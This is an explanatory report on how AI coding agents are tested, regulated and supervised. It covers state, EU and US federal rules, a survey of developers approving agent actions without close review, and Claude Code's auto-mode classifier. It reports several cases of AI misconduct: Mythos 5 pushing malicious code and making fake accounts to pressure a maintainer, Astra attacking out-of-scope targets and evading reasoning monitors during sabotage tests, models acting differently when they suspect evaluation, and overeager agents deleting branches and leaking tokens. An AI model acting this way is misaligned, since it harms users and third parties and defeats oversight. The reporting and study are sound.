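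Mowshowitz draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the November card. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to become harder over time, so he thinks similar scores for a newer model mean OpenAI is losing ground. He may be right, but the scores would also be similar if the model's behavior had stayed the same. Tests the model cannot distinguish from real work, or real work itself, would provide better evidence.

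### Failures that tests still find

A model's awareness that it is being tested gives more reason to doubt good results than bad ones. Astra attacked targets outside its exercise in 60 of AISI's 499 runs, even though it often considered that the environment might be simulated. If awareness always produced good behavior, the test would have found far fewer attacks. AISI cautions that if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that the targets are simulated, the result is notably weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

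Experience with another model gives some reason to doubt this defense. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

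Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They therefore recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that wrongly believes it is in a simulation can still harm real people.

Good results remain harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on the incident. Their training may have improved, or they may have been aware that they were being evaluated. If two expert organizations that examined the incident could not agree, a developer with only a system card has little chance of settling the question.

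Monitoring after release can supply some of the missing evidence. When it launched Astra, OpenAI began monitoring for misaligned behavior whenever outside customers use the model with tools, much as it already did inside the company. This covers real projects, which simulations only imitate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists monitoring as a protection alongside alignment, sandboxing and safeguards that block actions. However, both OpenAI and AISI have found that newer models are becoming harder to monitor.

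Monitoring also detects some failures only after they have affected a customer. OpenAI says its monitoring can stop activity that may be unauthorized, but a command that deletes a folder can finish in less than a second. If the monitor flags the deletion a minute later, OpenAI can use the case to improve the next model, but the customer still needs a backup to restore the folder.

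## Who decides that a model may be released

When SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused dangerous requests, it could report the problem but could not stop the release, and OpenAI decided what to do. As of December 2026, no rules in California, New York or the European Union, or at the US federal level, require an independent body to approve a coding agent before release, so a developer would be wrong to assume that these agents need approval as new medicines do. Some of the rules do require companies to assess and disclose certain risks, and in June a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two models it had already released.

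### The rules in December 2026

In the table, "operations" are the individual calculations done to train a model. Lawmakers use the total as a rough measure of how powerful the model is.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code | US federal testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Makers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Largely the same companies | Makers of general-purpose models; more duties above 10²⁵ operations | Nobody; companies volunteer |
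| Testing | Large companies assess catastrophic risks by their own methods | Same | Required for the most powerful models | Covers hacking and some weapons risks |
| Publication | Release framework, and a report with each model | Same | Summary of training data; the risk report goes to officials | Testing framework still unpublished in September |
| Outside review | Optional, but companies must disclose its extent | Same | The code calls for it, with exceptions | The government does the testing |
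| Approval before release | No | No | No | No |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | Executive order of June 2026 |

California's law leaves the main decisions to the company. *California SB 53* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, requires a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a release framework. The framework must explain how the company identifies catastrophic risks and how it reviews test results when deciding whether to release a model. The law doesn't specify which tests to run or which results are unacceptable.

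By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. A system card can serve as this report, and no official has to read it first. A company that used no outside testers could apparently comply by disclosing that.

SB 53 gives a company's promises some legal force. A large company that breaks its own framework, or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company this large. Still, a developer can trust a system card more than ordinary marketing on the risks the law covers.

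Those risks are far larger than anything most developers worry about. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do something specific, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade its user's control. Deleting a small company's only customer database would fall far below the threshold. The law doesn't require the maker to test for that failure or, usually, to report it to the state.

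New York's law will be similar. The governor signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states require identical frameworks and release reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* confirms that New York's report is also due before or at release, so the state adds no waiting period.

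The states differ more in how they handle incidents and enforcement. New York gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York is also creating an office that can write further rules, so its requirements could grow without a new law. Illinois has become the third state with a law of this kind, according to the American Enterprise Institute's report *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

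The EU asks for more outside involvement. Its AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send a risk report to the European Commission's AI Office around the time of release and to use independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find qualified ones. The AI Office doesn't issue a license, but the Commission can later order a company to restrict or recall a model. A developer in Europe can therefore reasonably expect officials to have received information about a powerful model, but not to have approved it.

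US federal testing depends on the companies' consent. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". According to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, the order also states that it creates no mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Companies may choose to give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release.

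The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, has voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the tests focus on cybersecurity risks and on biological and chemical weapons. So when a system card names a federal agency, the agency may have studied only whether the model could help an attacker.

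The newer federal tests measure hacking ability. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported on August 3 that the administration had settled the details of the tests, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had broken into other companies' systems. The White House official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results. The White House had still not published its testing framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Developers could not then find out what counted as a good result or whether a bad one had consequences.

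### How far the rules reach coding agents

The state laws cover Claude Code and Codex mainly through the models they run. CSIS notes that both SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on model developers. Under SB 53, a company that builds a code editor around somebody else's model doesn't have to test the editor or publish anything about it, unless the company also trains a large enough model of its own. This may help explain why published safety results existed for so few of the agents in the AI Agent Index.

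Even for Anthropic and OpenAI, SB 53 requires a new report only when they release a new or substantially modified model. If a company updates its harness so that the agent no longer asks before running commands, the change may affect users more than a new model would, but the law doesn't appear to require a report on it.

The EU Act also covers finished products, which it calls AI systems. Some high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, need a formal assessment before they go on sale, and most are assessed by their own makers. Ordinary coding agents, such as those that repair tests or update a website, are not on the high-risk list, so they don't need this assessment, which is the closest thing to product approval in these rules.

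### How a release framework works

A company's own release framework comes closer to an approval process, but the company approves its own models. It picks a dangerous ability, such as hacking, and describes levels of that ability that would call for stronger safeguards. It then tests each new model against those levels and decides whether the safeguards are good enough. Under SB 53, a large company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

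Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides, so reaching the top level doesn't automatically prevent a release.

OpenAI, for example, released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, even though it says the model meets the Critical threshold. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Before the release, OpenAI strengthened the model's protections by making it harder to trick into harmful work and training it to be more cautious with users flagged as potentially high risk.

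OpenAI also increased security inside the company, where employees use a model before the public does. It isolated Astra more strictly, encrypted its saved copies and monitored all its work. It also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use, though OpenAI still sets the standard and interprets the result.

The reasoning behind such a release is that a model's danger depends on its skill, but also on what people can get it to do and what it does unprompted. A model that could break into a bank may be acceptable if it reliably refuses and the company quickly catches any attempt. The decision then depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. OpenAI acknowledges that one safeguard, monitoring the model's displayed reasoning, has become less reliable because Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what appears there and less likely to include incriminating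 information. When testers instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI points out that these findings come mostly from tests that told the model to hide, and that Astra otherwise breaks fewer restrictions.

A company can also respond to a worrying result by limiting who gets the model, as Anthropic does by reserving Mythos for approved organizations. Readers misunderstand the framework if they assume that a company will cancel a release because of an alarming hacking score, or that a released model must have had a reassuring one.

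Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it relies more on published risk reports. Anthropic could still choose to delay a model, but developers can no longer assume that the policy would require it to.

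### Two models suspended after release

The events of June 2026 show that a government can act against a model even if it has no process for approving releases. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it received an export-control directive on June 12. Export controls normally limit the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. This directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were abroad or in the United States.

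The government barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to make sure it complied, so reports that the government suspended them for everyone are slightly inaccurate. Few services could start checking their users' nationality overnight, but the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* says AI companies now need to consider whether they must.

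The government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic believed the concern was a jailbreak that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Developers ask coding agents to do this every day, and it is also a good way to find flaws to attack. Anthropic said the demonstration had found only minor, already known flaws, and that other public models could find them too. This account comes from the company under restriction, and the government may have known something it did not share.

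The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Access began returning the next day, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards. The US government still restricted the model soon afterward, which would have surprised anyone who took the tests for official approval. Developers who relied on Fable 5 lost access without notice, although Anthropic's other models stayed available. The reason for the restriction was unrelated to whether the agent was safe to use on their own files.

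### What the public wants, and what it may believe

Most Americans want somebody other than the company to check AI before release. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a Gallup survey in which 72% said independent experts should conduct safety tests. Fewer chose the government (48%) or each company (37%). People could evidently choose more than one answer, since the figures total more than 100%, so some may want experts to repeat the company's tests.

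In a Verasight poll on June 18 and 19, 2026, 89% of respondents supported independent review, most of them strongly, and 80% supported letting the federal government block the release of a risky system. When the government and a company disagree over safety, 49% would generally give the government the final say and 16% the company. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were unavailable at the time of the poll, so some respondents may have had that dispute in mind.

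In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters conducted on June 10 and 11, just before the suspension, 65% preferred required review and 22% preferred voluntary review. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight wordings, so the exact figures depend a good deal on how the question is asked.

People can want a rule whether or not they think it already exists, so these results don't show how many people think independent approval is already required. Asking about "requiring" a review may even suggest to respondents that none is required now. A poll could measure the belief by asking whether a company needs official permission to release a powerful model, with "don't know" as an option.

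Verasight asked whom people trusted more to determine whether "the model" was safe. In response, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the US government and 14% chose Anthropic. This suggests that many people knew little about a prominent dispute over a model's safety. It doesn't show what they thought had happened before the model's release. The UK focus groups that imagined official inspectors are still closer evidence of that. None of these polls singled out developers.

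### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic is among those who want the law to change. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a June 2026 essay that transparency laws were not enough and that Mythos Preview had shown the cybersecurity risks were real. He wanted mandatory tests for risks related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that each leading developer should have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of its tests and risk reports.

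How strong such a system is depends on what happens after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, compares Anthropic's plan to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. The evaluator in OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, could not block a release. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer who knew that an outsider had examined the model would still have to find out what the outsider concluded and whether OpenAI acted on it.

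The June suspension is a different argument for a formal process. LawAI, a research group that studies AI law, objects to the government using powers not designed for advanced AI without giving the company due process. It calls for legislation as soon as possible. Even someone who doubts that officials can judge a model's safety might prefer a process with published criteria and a right of appeal over a letter sent at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic made much the same point when it complied with the directive.

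The White House has argued against any government oversight of models, saying in a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding that such "government overreach would have chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The post appeared around the time of the executive order, less than two weeks before the administration restricted two models. The administration's actions were harder on one company than a predictable review might have been, although the restriction lasted only 18 days.

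A more practical objection is that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, which is why AEI favors mandatory transparency as a starting point. Anthropic published at least six system cards between June and November 2026. An agency that spent 30 days on each, one after another, would have needed about six months for that one company. It could review several models at once, but only with enough qualified staff. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's proposed system needs does not exist yet, including definitions of the thresholds and institutions to do the assessing.

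Amodei went further in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause. Blocking training rather than release would let the government act before a company's own employees start using a dangerous model.

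David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The concern is that large companies will help write rules that only they can afford to follow. In Verasight's June poll, 43% of Americans thought the industry's proposed regulations were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. A proposal can benefit Anthropic and still make people safer, so these suspicions don't settle whether the plan is good.

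Mandatory approval could also encourage a mistake that developers may already be making, which is to treat a narrow check as a general guarantee. An agency might clear a model on biological weapons and hacking without testing whether it deletes the wrong folder, but many users would probably assume the approval covered that too. For the approval to be useful to them, the agency would have to state which risks it examined, and in which harness.

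Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted to let the government block model releases and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. The draft would also override state AI laws. In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan negotiated a separate bill on the safety of the most advanced models, which LawAI describes as comprehensive. If Congress overrides SB 53 without a similar publication requirement, developers could gain a government check on the most dangerous models but lose their legal right to see the results of the company's own checks.

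## Careful with code, less careful with actions

No official has to approve a coding agent before release, so the user who answers a permission prompt is often the last person who can stop a harmful action. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, reports a survey of 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was almost as high among people who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote.

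### Who answered the survey

In August and September 2026, the researchers recruited participants first through social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, which mainly reached people in North America. To reach people elsewhere, they then used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants in both groups could receive $6.

An open survey that pays $6 is likely to attract careless or fraudulent answers, and the researchers kept only about a third of the submissions.

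| Screening step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| All submissions | | 583 |
| Incomplete, duplicate, failed attention checks and similar | 122 | 461 |
| Completed too quickly | 251 | 210 |
| Suspicious on manual review | 7 | 203 |

Five of the 583 submissions came from respondents that identified themselves as bots or language models. One that reached manual review included an answer beginning "A strong survey response would be:", which looks like text pasted from a chatbot.

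The time limit removed 251 submissions, more than any other exclusion step. The survey was meant to take 20 to 30 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone from the social media channel who finished in under 13. Some of these submissions may have been honest answers from quick readers. The main results pointed in the same direction in both channels, although some estimates for the social media group alone were too uncertain to rule out no effect.

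The remaining sample does not represent all developers. Everyone in it currently used agents, half of them daily, and 64% lived in the United States. People who had given up on agents, perhaps because they distrusted them, could not take part. Nobody checked the answers against approval logs. Developers who approve prompts by reflex may not remember doing so, or may not want to admit it, so the true share who do it could be higher than 64%.

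### Why code review can miss a harmful action

A developer reviews code after the agent has written it. The changes appear in a diff, a line-by-line display of what is new, which the developer can reread the next day. But to approve an action, the developer has to predict its effect before it happens, often in the middle of other work.

Suppose an agent fixing a failing test asks to clear a folder of temporary data, and the folder also contains the only copy of some customer files. The developer approves, the test passes, and the diff shows a correct two-line repair, but nothing in the diff shows that the files are gone. An agent that reads a password and sends it to an outside service may leave no trace in the code either. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) notes that an agent can complete the stated task and still cause damage through actions "the user never sanctioned".

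*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Deletion accounted for 39% of these and leaked secrets for 17%. In 42%, the harm reached beyond the project folder, where a diff of the project would not show it.

Most affected users noticed immediately, but 10% found out later and 8% remained unaware, typically after an agent had silently leaked a password or key. These figures cover only cases where the researchers could tell what the user knew. The 8% is probably too low, because people can't report harm they never discover, and the cases behind that figure became public only through security researchers.

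### What developers approve without close review

About half of the survey's respondents said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents generated. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven action types without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant. With about 100 people in each group, careful code reviewers could be up to 19 percentage points less likely to approve actions this way, or up to 7 points more likely. They may be somewhat more careful about approving actions, but a manager can't assume that a developer who reviews code carefully also reviews actions closely before approving them.

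People also had to rate their own carefulness, and those ratings may be inaccurate. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 36 people in which participants who generally rated themselves as more thorough did not spend more time checking or run more checks than the others. If the same is true of the survey, some of the "careful" reviewers were no more careful than anyone else, which could hide a real difference between the groups.

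The share of developers who often approved an agent's actions without close review ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Developers were apparently more careful where the danger was easier to see. But internet access is risky too, because an agent that has read a password usually needs a connection to send it anywhere.

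The 64% figure includes anyone who often approved even one type of action without close review. A developer who does this only for web searches therefore counts the same as one who never reads a prompt. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit, not a mistake, because it can be sensible for familiar, low-risk actions. The 21% figure is more worrying, since few files are as risky to expose as those that contain secrets.

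People who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four of the seven action types without close review, including destructive commands and reading secrets. They may have learned to look for concrete changes, or they may be more careful in general. Most other review habits had no clear link with approval without close review. People who consulted documentation were more likely to approve reading secrets without close review, for no obvious reason.

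Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Without a record, a developer who approves the wrong command may have trouble working out what happened.

### More autonomy without more safeguards

A developer who gives an agent more freedom could compensate by reading its requests more closely or adding protections. Wu and colleagues found no sign that people did this. They asked how much autonomy respondents gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. They compared each activity with each of the seven action types, for a total of 77 pairs.

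In 48 of the 77 pairs, people who granted more autonomy also approved actions without close review more often. The correlations were weak to moderate, ranging from 0.16 to 0.43. None of the 110 pairs comparing autonomy with the use of safeguards showed a significant link.

The two questions may partly measure the same relaxed attitude toward agents. But autonomy in documentation and research was not significantly linked with approval habits, which suggests the overlap is limited. Autonomy in planning, architecture and security work was linked with less review of all seven action types.

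An agent's autonomy also seems to depend more on who is using it than on the kind of work. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation in autonomy, and differences between activities only 2%. Much of the rest may come from how each person varies autonomy from task to task, or from measurement error. Two colleagues on the same project could therefore supervise the same agent very differently, and the less careful one might have access to the live database.

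### Knowing about the risks

Developers who knew about security problems with agents reported approving agents' actions less carefully than those who didn't. Of all respondents, 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or concerning practice, such as an agent writing a password directly into code. Of these, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such incident or concern.

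The researchers report this difference as an odds ratio of 3.02, meaning the odds of approving without close review were about three times as high among people who knew of a problem. Of those 147 people, 103 approved this way and 44 did not, or about 2.3 to 1. Among the other 46, the split was 20 to 26, or about 0.8 to 1. People who knew of a problem were, however, only about 1.6 times as likely to approve without close review (70% versus 43%). With only 46 people in the smaller group, the true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.46 to 6.38.

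Learning about an incident is unlikely to make someone careless. Heavier use of agents could explain part of the link, since people who work with agents all day have more chances to hear about problems and more prompts to answer. Experienced Claude Code users also turn on full automatic approval more often than newcomers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The word "often" could also contribute, since someone who closely reads 90% of 200 daily prompts still approves 20 a day without doing so and might call that often.

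To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for recruitment channel. The odds ratio fell only slightly, to 2.76, so these measures of use explain little of the link. But the adjustment did not cover how many prompts people see or how risky their tasks are, and these may differ even between two people who have both used agents daily for a year.

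Approving everything could also come before awareness of an incident, because a developer who does so is more likely to have something go wrong and then count as aware. People who know more about security may also define "close review" more strictly, and so admit more often that they fall short of it.

The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported the same pattern. They approved six of the seven action types without close review more often than other respondents did. Some may have had strong protections around the agent, such as a separate test environment, that made individual approval prompts less important, but the survey can't show whether that was the reason.

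### What careless approval says about trust

Of these developers, 64% were very or extremely concerned about excessive agent permissions, and 62% about unsafe commands. Those who were more concerned were more likely to take some privacy precautions, such as removing sensitive details before writing a prompt, but not to use more safeguards.

Other research finds that people set up their agents cautiously. In Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals, 63% rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% blocked them from making unapproved system changes. But a developer can require an agent to ask permission and still approve almost everything. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% required approval or warnings before risky actions, and about the same share often approved something without close review.

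The survey measured reported habits and concerns, so the 64% does not establish that most developers trust their agents too much; that would be an inference. Wu and colleagues did not report asking whether people thought the maker had tested the agent's commands or an outside body had approved the agent. Someone could approve a deletion because they believe Anthropic has made such accidents almost impossible, or because they want to finish work for the day.

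### Overtrust, fatigue, time pressure and poor prompts

Dissanayake and colleagues measured something close to overtrust. They had people write programs with a coding agent that sometimes made hidden mistakes, such as writing billing code that ignored refunds. Participants failed to fix the mistake in 43 of 71 tasks, and in 79% of those failures they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

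A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes when the previous task had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when they had completed a correct task since the failure. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. The experiment tested code review, and people may trust an agent's commands more or less than its code.

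Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, distinguish approval fatigue from automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a central weakness of asking users to approve each action. A third of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they had become less careful over time, which could reflect fatigue or growing trust.

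Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission policy, and they found no way to approve actions in advance. They concluded that commercial agents often make users choose between frequent prompts and an AI reviewer they can barely inspect or control.

However, fewer prompts may not be enough to make people read them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. One group had to approve every action. Another group first set rules for when the assistant could act without asking, had to ask, or must never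 act, and then saw about 11 prompts on average.

The group with more prompts approved 40% of the unrequested actions, while the group with its own rules approved 67% of those it was asked about. If fatigue were the main cause, the first group should have approved a larger share. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. The second group also saw no prompts for actions its members had ruled out or allowed in advance, so the two percentages don't cover quite the same decisions. Some people may also have felt that they had already made the important decisions when they wrote the rules.

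Time pressure can lead people to approve work they don't trust. Half of the respondents in Wu and colleagues' survey agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. An interviewee told Dissanayake and colleagues that they were less attentive when rushed because "I just need to get it done, even if it is lower quality". Both examples concern an agent's output, but deadlines presumably have a similar effect on how people respond to its prompts.

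Prompts can also contain too little information for even a careful reader to make a good decision. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, a routine-looking command that runs whatever instructions the file contains. User review played a part in 105 of their 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions to run automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both.

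The best experimental evidence concerns these uninformative prompts. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse actions under one of four prompt designs. In one scenario, the user had allowed an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor a file that contained the raw invoices. A conventional prompt showed only a short description of the action, while fuller ones added the user's original instructions and the file's history.

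| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

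Most of the improvement came from adding information. The difference between the last two designs could be due to chance. With the fuller prompts, people's stated confidence also more closely matched how often they were right. Poor prompts may therefore cause some of what looks like overtrust, by leaving out evidence that would have made people doubt.

Better prompts would not solve the whole problem. Even with the most detailed design, participants approved nearly one unsafe action in four, and each decision took about twice as long as with the short description. At that rate, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. The more detailed prompts could add to fatigue, but an experiment with 12 decisions per person can't measure that.

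### How researchers could separate the causes

Any of the four causes can produce the same careless approval, and several can affect the same person. A researcher can learn little from a quick click, since someone who is confident, tired or rushed may approve equally fast. The table lists observations that would point to one cause more than the others.

| Cause | Observation that would support it |
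|---|---|
| Overtrust | People rate harm as unlikely when they approve, even with few prompts and plenty of time, and become stricter after learning the agent's real failure rate |
| Fatigue | The same person reads the early prompts in a session more closely than similar prompts later on, and improves after a break |
| Time pressure | People approve more unsafe actions when researchers set a shorter deadline, with the same prompts |
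| Uninformative prompts | People read carefully but still approve harmful actions, and do better when the prompt shows the effects |

An especially useful approach would be to ask people, just before they approve an action, how likely it is to cause harm. An overtrusting developer would say harm was unlikely, while a tired one might admit to not having read the request. The question could make people more careful, so researchers would have to ask it only some of the time.

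Wu and colleagues suggest another possibility, that developers who watch an agent work and interrupt it when necessary pay less attention to prompts. In their survey, 57% said they supervised agents this way. Interrupting may work for a long code change that is going wrong, but it won't stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

Researchers could test whether beliefs about pre-release checks matter by giving a random half of participants the information on destructive actions from the agent's system card. If those participants then read prompts more closely, some of their earlier carelessness probably came from overestimating the checks. If their behavior didn't change, that explanation would be less likely, though they might also have ignored or forgotten the information.

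### What would persuade developers to grant more autonomy

The survey also asked people to describe in their own words what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. The researchers sorted 175 answers into four categories, and an answer could belong to more than one.

| What people wanted | Examples | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | Getting the work right, checking it, understanding the project | 66% |
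| Observable agents | Showing what they do and why, asking instead of guessing | 35% |
| Bounded agents | Permissions, approval points, protection for sensitive data | 34% |
| Reversible actions | Undo functions, saved checkpoints, sandboxes | 19% |

59% of the answers asked for at least one of the last three. Limits and visibility came up less often when the researchers asked people for the one thing they would fix or add. Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for a single improvement. Many developers may want a more capable agent first and think about controls only when they imagine letting it work unsupervised.

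None of the categories covers pre-release testing or independent approval. Some people who asked for reliability may have wanted to see test results, but most of the examples describe what the agent does while it works. This weakly suggests that developers expect to learn whether an agent deserves more freedom by using it rather than by reading about its maker's checks.

An undo function would help with many, but not all, of the mistakes that careless approval lets through. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, so the user can recover a deleted file. The system can't reverse the exposure of a password the agent has already read, so it requires the user's approval before the agent can access sensitive files. Users therefore still have to read permission prompts, though for fewer actions.

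## When software approves the agent's actions

Users who approve actions without reading them could let software read them instead. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model called a classifier allows or blocks actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts and presents the feature as a remedy for approval fatigue. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier missed 17% of a small set of dangerous actions, but in a later study it caught far more than human reviewers did.

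### Why Anthropic built auto mode

For users tired of prompts, the main alternatives used to be setting up a sandbox, which needs new settings whenever the agent needs something outside it, or turning off nearly all checks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Without a classifier, these users would often have let the agent act with no review.

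Anthropic also keeps a log of its own agents' misbehavior. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such agents "overeager" because they were trying to help but did more than the user wanted. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly to catch this behavior and honest mistakes, such as treating a shared system as a private test copy.

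Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as a research preview in March. By July, all users could turn it on, and in August Anthropic began making it the default.

### From request to decision

Each action goes through these steps until one of them settles it, according to Anthropic's current documentation:

1. Claude Code looks for a rule the user has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule usually lets the action run. Auto mode suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.

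2. If no rule applies, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project.

3. Claude Code sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

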